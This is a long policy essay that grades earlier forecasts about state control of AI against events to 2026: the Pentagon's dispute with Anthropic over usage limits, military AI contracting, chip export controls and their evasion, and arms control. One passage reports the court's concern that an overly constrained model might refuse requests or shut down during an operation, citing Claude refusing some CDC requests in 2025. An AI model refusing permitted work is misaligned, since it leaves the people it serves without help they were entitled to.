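China is the most likely example of state leadership in AI. In its 2017 plan, the government set a national target and promised public money. In January 2025, state investors created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and city governments have bought shares in developers such as Zhipu. Since August 2023, companies have also had to submit many of the generative AI services they offer to the Chinese public for a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

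Even so, the best-known Chinese models come from businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed company, and Moonshot raised its money from private investors. The Chinese state directs AI companies more than the American government does and sets firmer terms for them, but it doesn't own the leading developers either. Its support also hasn't closed the equipment gap with the United States. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites an analyst, Leicht, who says that no other country, including China, comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. American export controls are part of the reason, so the gap is a poor test of whether state direction works.

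### Setting terms for companies

The strongest American example of government control in 2026 came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Lawfare describes. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Axios quotes the research firm Gartner as saying this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

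The government had real power even without owning a data centre, but that power was narrow. It stopped a product without controlling what Anthropic would build next, and the company introduced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. The EFF, a digital rights group, points out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. For those, the government relied on a voluntary system that encourages companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. Regulators of genetically modified crops had standing rules about who must prove what, whereas in June 2026 Washington had to rely on emergency orders and voluntary cooperation.

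Kim doubts that governments outside the laboratories can do much better, because they can't see where the technology is going, and the companies don't fully know either. This is a serious problem for rules written in advance, but less so for rules that require companies to test a finished model and show the results to an official.

### Could state leadership simply be late?

Defenders of the nuclear and aerospace precedents can reply that it is too early to judge. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without government money, and the armed forces became the industry's dominant customer only through two world wars. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, but the Army took charge of developing the bomb only in 1942. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid supports the same reply. On a generous reading, his forecast runs until the end of 2028, so it hasn't failed yet.

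The reply is fair, but a late government takeover of AI would be harder than the Army's wartime takeover of nuclear work. No company owned a plutonium factory in 1942, so the Army had nobody to displace. In 2026 the data centres belong to some of the richest companies in the world, which have shareholders and millions of customers.

The reply also needs limits, because otherwise "late" could describe any outcome. Good evidence of state ownership would be an order or law putting a leading company's models and research staff under federal direction, or a public budget large enough to train frontier models in government facilities. Good evidence of steering would be a leading developer that earned most of its revenue from government contracts and changed its research plans to keep them. Another task force or a small shareholding wouldn't count. A secret programme is possible, but a frontier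 programme would need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide.

| Form of leadership | Grade by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the work | Not yet tested | No government owns the leading developers, but Aschenbrenner's date has not passed |
| Steering as main funder and customer | Failed | Companies pay for frontier AI and sell it mostly to private customers |
| Setting terms for private owners | Held in part | Washington has stopped a release, but its testing before release is voluntary |

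The "not yet tested" label applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast. The expectation that AI would develop inside government, as the atomic bomb did, has been wrong for a decade.

Companies have led AI development, as Allen and Chan expected, but predicting this took little knowledge of history. Companies were already ahead in 2017, and someone who knew nothing about earlier technologies would have guessed that they would stay there. Leung deserves more credit for predicting in 2019 that the state would become more inclined and more able to control AI while private firms went on developing it. At the time, the simple expectation was that Washington would continue to leave those firms alone.

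## Did AI companies and researchers refuse to work for the military?

In 2018 it looked as if they might. That March, journalists revealed that Google was a contractor on Project Maven. Employees wrote a protest letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned, according to Leung. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse, and days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October the company cited those principles when it pulled out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

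Google staff also objected to Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine the company was developing for China. Google's privacy team confronted managers over the project's use of Chinese search data. The managers then moved several groups of engineers to other work, which effectively ended the project.

Only about one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company had signed the Maven letter, and many of those were not AI researchers. Many commentators still concluded that AI companies would stay out of defence and that their researchers had something close to a veto. This was plausible because good AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

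### Why Leung expected the opposite

Leung expected researchers to lose influence as companies took over research funding. A scientist who disliked a contract would then have to persuade an employer who controlled their salary and laboratory.

A refusal by one company also leaves the government free to buy from another. Anduril began working on Project Maven after Google's decision, and Leung thought it plausible that Anduril was taking over Google's part. Booz Allen Hamilton had an $886 million contract to supply machine learning to the government, and BAE Systems and Cisco were also selling to the Pentagon. Microsoft stayed in the cloud competition that Google had left, even though employees asked it to withdraw.

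Leung also described how, in the 1980s, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to build military AI. The group argued that the extreme uncertainty and high stakes of war made it the wrong place to use AI. The programme still ran for about a decade.

She therefore thought that Dragonfly, like Maven, might be an anomaly. She forecast a split between willing and unwilling firms, with low-profile defence contractors mostly willing. That forecast would fail if the leading companies all refused, and would be weakened if none did.

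### Google came back, and its rivals joined it

Google soon returned to military contracting. In December 2022 it won a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the Asilomar AI Principles eight years earlier. He and a colleague now wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

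OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and later that year it agreed to work with Anduril on defence against drones. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Money alone probably doesn't explain the change. The $200 million ceiling is about a thousandth of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, and none of these companies depended on Pentagon orders as aerospace firms did. Rivalry with China and the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable, and companies facing new regulation had reason to want political support in Washington.

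### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic was willing to do a good deal of military work. The Pentagon began using its model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

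In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

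Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

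Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

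Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth relied on | A 2010 provision on buying national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 2026: Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation | 8 April 2026: the appeals court refused to suspend the designation |
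| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: Lin struck the designation down as unlawful retaliation | 25 September 2026: the appeals court upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic's refusal as a security threat, though nobody disputed that it could choose another supplier. The appeals court majority in Washington thought it could treat the refusal that way, because an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and ruin an important operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This worry has some basis, since in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Michael also said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to get an exception to one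 of its limits, which would work poorly during a battle.

But Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and the health agency had not been using the version built for national security. The evidence supports the Pentagon's wish for a different contract much better than it supports the idea that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

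The Washington designation was still in force in late 2026. In early September, before the Washington appeals court's main ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk despite Lin's decision (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to agree to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

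Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. By June the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. But Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos.

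### Maven went to war without Google

Project Maven grew after Google left. Palantir, a data analysis company with a long record of intelligence work, became its main software supplier. By 2024 American forces were using the system to help find targets for airstrikes in the Middle East, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every minute and a half, though many officers work in parallel and planners had probably chosen some targets beforehand. The military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according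 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which the phase-out period allowed, but what Claude did is much less clear. One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

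If people did approve each strike, this use of Claude was probably within Anthropic's limits, which ruled out autonomous killing but not AI that helps an officer choose targets. Amodei had written in February that his company had never objected to particular military operations. Michael accused an Anthropic executive of questioning Claude's use in an earlier operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

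### The willing firms were not the ones Leung expected

Leung was right that AI companies would not unite against defence work. She also predicted that firms would face more pressure to serve national security, and Hegseth's ultimatum is a clear example of that pressure.

She was mostly wrong about who would cooperate. Palantir and Anduril roughly fit her description, since both sell mainly to governments and large organisations, but OpenAI, Google and xAI do not. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, probably the world's best-known AI product, and Google's refusal had started the debate.

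The Pentagon probably turned to the most visible firms because it wanted frontier AI and only a few companies could make it. A traditional contractor could label drone footage or connect databases, but it couldn't train a model to rival Claude or GPT. Leung had predicted that the state would depend more on commercial technology. Her expectation about low-profile contractors didn't fit well with that prediction, because this dependence pushed the state towards prominent ones.

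It is hard to identify a group that was unwilling to cooperate, because by December 2026 no leading American AI developer was refusing military work altogether. Leung defined cooperation as selling products and services for the nation's defence and security, and by that definition Anthropic was willing, since it wanted to keep selling with two restrictions. The companies differed over the terms, and the government punished Anthropic for insisting on its restrictions.

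The prediction that firms would split has held in part. It did much better than the popular view of 2018, but beat the simple expectation that firms would carry on as before by less. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling to the military in 2019 while Google held back, so anyone who expected no change would also have predicted a split, though they would have been wrong about Google.

### Did researchers lose influence?

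In 2018 a protest led Google's managers to reconsider a contract, but in April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google didn't agree to this, and nine months later it deleted its pledge against weapons.

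Employees of OpenAI and Google made another attempt in March 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic. Acting in a personal capacity, they filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court. Siding publicly with a competitor took some courage, but OpenAI had already signed its deal, and the court ruled for the Pentagon. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, perhaps partly to reassure its staff. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

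Anthropic is the best evidence against Leung's prediction. Amodei and other researchers founded the company after leaving OpenAI, and he told the Pentagon that giving up the two limits would contradict their purpose in starting it. Leung's model treats researchers and firms as separate actors, with firms holding the money, so it does not fit researchers well when they raise billions of dollars and become the employer. These researchers could keep their own company from accepting the Pentagon's terms, at a cost that Anthropic puts in the billions of dollars, but the Pentagon could still turn to their competitors.

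Researchers' bargaining power over their own careers has grown since 2019. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. That protest was far more powerful than the one over Maven, but it was about who ran the company, and OpenAI's staff have not tried anything on that scale over a military contract.

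AI researchers have also had a lot of influence on public debate. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Politicians took up the subject within months. Researchers have had less consistent influence on their own employers' safety policies. In May 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise it, but that same month it disbanded the team working on the control of very capable AI.

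Leung expected the state to restrict researchers as well. It has done so to some extent. In 2020 the United States banned many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to their country's military. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models is similar in spirit. But most of the new secrecy in AI research came from companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. Other leading developers have also become more secretive.

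Leung's prediction that researchers would lose influence has also held in part. She correctly predicted that they would become less able to stop military contracts, at a time when recent events suggested the opposite. But the prediction is too broad as a general claim, because researchers gained bargaining power and a larger public audience over the same years. They lost influence over military work mainly because the Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from and the companies wanted its business, and higher salaries didn't change that.

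## Did controlling AI chips turn out like controlling uranium or like controlling encryption?

Since October 2022, the American government has tried to keep AI from a rival country mainly by restricting exports of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Two precedents suggested different outcomes. Controls on nuclear material helped slow the spread of the bomb, while American controls on encryption software in the 1990s often failed to keep it from spreading abroad.

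### Why uranium was easier to control than encryption

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb makers want about 90%. The other atoms are chemically almost identical and only about 1% heavier, so separating them takes thousands of precisely built centrifuges or a very large plant of an older type. A country that steals a bomb design still has to build an enrichment plant, buy parts that few companies make, and hide the work from satellites and inspectors. Suppliers can slow the country down by refusing to sell it the parts.

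In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Dozens more had the ability to build them. Scarce material can't fully explain why they didn't, since alliances and treaties also gave countries reasons not to acquire the weapons.

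Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally sell foreigners only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to guess a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the United States had 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

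The US government had nothing scarce to withhold when it tried to control encryption, because the mathematics was public and anyone could copy a finished program for free. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales to these competitors, and in January 2000 the government began letting them export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

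The encryption controls did somewhat delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. Foreign users of Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, got a version with weak encryption by default, and many of them probably never looked for a stronger one.

Vermeer concludes that governments can control physical things much more easily than non-physical ones, and that successful regimes usually focus on the physical part. He thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI if dangerous systems need large resources and hardware that officials can monitor, and he advises caution about the encryption model. His view is sensible, but he was writing two years after the chip controls began, so he wasn't forecasting them.

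### What the earlier authors expected

Leung predicted, mostly from the example of encryption, that AI would face export controls, which would work poorly on software and meet resistance. She was considering technologies, knowledge and talent in general, and chips played little part in her argument, which fits her low rating of microprocessors' relevance to security.

Allen and Chan based their third lesson, that government must both promote and restrain commerce, on the Nene jet engine, a case that needs some adjustment for chips. Soviet engineers could take a Nene apart and build their own, but a Chinese engineer who takes apart an advanced Nvidia chip learns much less, because the hard part is manufacturing it. TSMC in Taiwan makes these chips with machines that very few companies can supply. The military risk in selling a chip therefore comes mostly from what the buyer does with that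 chip.

They concluded from their fifth lesson, about shifting national interests, that the United States should try to shape how costly and complex a technology is. A rich country has an advantage in any contest that stays expensive. Chip controls apply this advice by raising the price of computing power for Chinese developers.

They also judged in 2017 that AI development had few physical signs that others could detect. This was reasonable when a few racks of computers were enough to train a leading system. By September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nobody can hide a site that large from satellites or the grid operator.

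But a satellite image doesn't show what the computers are doing or who is renting them. Hatz records the objection that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is digital and difficult to detect. The objection still holds for a trained model, which fits on a few disk drives. It partly holds for chips too, because they give off no radiation and a smuggler can carry them in a suitcase.

### Four years of changing rules

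The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first rules on AI chips in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip above set limits on its computing speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions of its chips for China that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits, and a year later BIS changed the limits to cover them too.

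| Date | What BIS did | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Closed the gap for chips with slower connections | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", with worldwide chip licensing and a control on some model weights | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
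| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of some advanced chips case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and sales to five more countries, and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule | Mostly tighter |

The diffusion rule included the government's broadest attempt to control AI software. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes new limits on exporting "closed" model weights, the trained parameters that a developer keeps private. BIS left out open-weight models, which anyone can already download. Companies were due to start complying in May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. It removed the control on weights from its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting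 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The United States went further in relaxing its controls on chips. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales and had them review each application instead. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume that American customers received, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

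This arrangement looks like an attempt to follow Allen and Chan's third lesson by promoting and restraining commerce in the same rule, but it worked poorly as commerce. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China.

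The Hong Kong figure is probably rough. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far less than an H200 costs, so most must have been sold in other quarters or still belonged to suppliers. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean that Beijing, not Washington, was keeping these chips out of Chinese data centres. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, had reported in August that approved companies could use most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, only outside the mainland.

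Until the November 2026 rule on rented computing, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Earlier that year, BIS (2026) had reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country, but this requirement did not stop those companies from renting chips that someone else owned.

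Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and so scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of the computing power in a frontier data centre. Operators already above the limit had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

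According to the announcement by BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, oddly, directed and wrote the rule. The Commerce Department had lost some control of its own policy. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, amid a wider split in the administration over chip sales.

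### How many chips reached China anyway?

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they count power the same way Epoch AI does, that is more than one and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2.

The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country that made them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of about $350,000 to $450,000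 each, a price that fits AI servers and little else. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more.

An average price can't show which chips were inside a server or whether the seller had a licence. The larger 1.5 gigawatt estimate comes from SemiAnalysis and also depends on the firm's private data, which it sells to subscribers. Still, the trade figures make it hard to believe that smuggling is minor. American investigators have been looking at suspected diversion since at least 2024, when they opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries.

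Chinese companies have gained some of their access to restricted chips without smuggling. They rent computers in South-East Asia, and Nanos and colleagues point out that they can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. Developers can use somebody else's chips over a connection, whereas foreigners who wanted strong encryption in the 1990s needed a copy of the program.

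### What China makes for itself

Chinese companies are also replacing Nvidia in their home market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate domestic sales for AI servers. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports a projected share of roughly 60% for Huawei alone by the end of 2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the market.

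These shares don't show whether supply meets demand, because if imports fall to almost nothing, domestic firms can hold 90% of the market even while buyers get far fewer chips than they want. Hart puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, when running language models, and at about one-seventh of the speed of the newer B300 on very low-precision calculations. These are trade-press estimates, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei itself admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. That month it also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months.

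Total computing power matters more than market share. In 2025 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and would have missed hidden clusters, so China's true share could easily be higher.

### What the lag of open-weight models shows

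The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

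The three-month gap doesn't show whether the chip controls failed or preserved a narrow American lead, because nobody knows how good Kimi would have been without them. It might have matched the American models, or it might have been three months behind for other reasons. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though no export control stopped Amazon from buying chips. Something other than access to hardware, perhaps talent or the company's priorities, must account for much of Amazon's gap.

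The lag also compares open models with closed ones, so it can miss the best work on both sides. American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. Chinese developers may have trained their models on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, and a short lag would then show that they got around the controls, not that chips don't matter. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, which reduces the computing they need.

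A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. If the leading models improve at a rate *r* and the followers are *L* months behind, the gap is roughly *r* × *L*, so if progress doubles in speed, a constant three-month lag means twice the gap. The lag also compares only each side's best model. A country short of chips might train one excellent model but be unable to run it for many users, or to run thousands of copies to do research.

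A better test would measure whether Chinese developers' progress changed soon after each tightening of the rules, compared with developers elsewhere who could still buy chips freely. Even this would give only a rough answer, because there are few such developers and the rules keep changing.

### Did the controls work?

The best evidence that chip controls have constrained China is the behaviour of its companies. They have bought servers by roundabout routes and rented computers in other countries, which would make little sense if domestic chips were just as good and plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Controls on chipmaking machines probably matter most in the long run, because they limit how fast Huawei and its suppliers can fill the shortage. Uranium controls work in a similar way, by holding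 up a country that knows how to build a weapon but lacks the facilities and material.

Another argument against the chip controls, besides their leaks, is that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as the encryption controls helped foreign software firms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument for years, and told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious financial interest in saying so, but Beijing's refusal of large H200 imports suggests that it also sees a protected home market as valuable. Neither the uranium controls nor the encryption controls had prepared American officials for a buyer refusing the technology.

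Chips also differ from uranium politically. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux, who argues that the main nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The largest suppliers were then on the same side. With chips, one of the two leading AI powers is restricting the other, which has strong reasons to evade the controls and the money to build a substitute.

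The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, without keeping the best Chinese models far behind. Chips, like uranium, have proved controllable because few can produce them, but officials have much more trouble tracking chips than uranium once they leave the factory.

| Claim | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will turn to export controls (Leung) | Held | Held in part |
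| The controls will have limited effect (Leung) | Held in part | Not yet tested |
| Companies and researchers will resist (Leung) | Held in part | Held in part |
| AI development has few physical markers (Allen and Chan) | Failed for frontier data centres | Held |
| Government must both promote and restrain commerce (Allen and Chan) | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| The United States should shape how costly the technology is (Allen and Chan) | Held in part | Not yet tested |

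Leung's forecast about the use of controls was less daring than it now looks, because the Commerce Department had already opened its review in 2018, and anyone who simply expected that review to lead to something would also have been right. She was also right that companies would resist, but Nvidia resisted more than the AI developers did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has publicly argued for stricter chip controls, and researchers have organised no protest against the controls on the scale of the Maven protest.

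Allen and Chan's advice to both promote and restrain commerce remains untested for hardware, because the H200 arrangement lasted less than a year and nobody has shown whether the chips sold under it helped China's armed forces. Their advice on cost did better, at least in that Chinese developers now have to work harder to get computing power.

The doubt about software remains untested mainly because BIS never enforced its control on model weights. BIS exempted open-weight models from the start, conceding that it couldn't recall a file anyone may download, which is the lesson of encryption. But a closed model stays on its developer's servers and foreign users never receive a copy, so the Commerce Department's June 2026 order could take two Anthropic models offline within hours. No official in the 1990s could have done that to PGP. A closed model becomes as hard to control as PGP only if someone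 steals or publishes its weights.

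## Did states agree to limit military AI?

By December 2026, no treaty limited the military use of AI. Unlike an export control, which one government can impose alone, arms control requires rivals to accept limits on themselves. The closest states came was on 21 November, when the parties to a UN weapons convention agreed in Geneva to keep working until 2028 on an agreement about autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They did not settle whether the agreement would be binding.

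Early writers disagreed about how much hope there was for limiting military AI. Allen and Chan dismissed broad bans but not narrow limits. According to the Belfer Center's summary, they recommended studying which AI applications the United States should seek to restrict by treaty. They also proposed keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Two years later, Matthijs Maas found more grounds for hope in nuclear history.

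### What happened to the 1899 ban

Allen and Chan based their lesson on the Hague declaration of 1899, which prohibited dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. States renewed the declaration in 1907, the year Allen and Chan say it was abandoned. The original five-year ban ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905 for its first parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit because aircraft might one day strike accurately enough to shorten wars.

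The *Declaration (XIV) Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) extended the prohibition until the close of a third peace conference, but the First World War broke out before that conference could meet. *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, lagen.nu's Swedish copy of Red Cross treaty data, still lists the declaration as in force.

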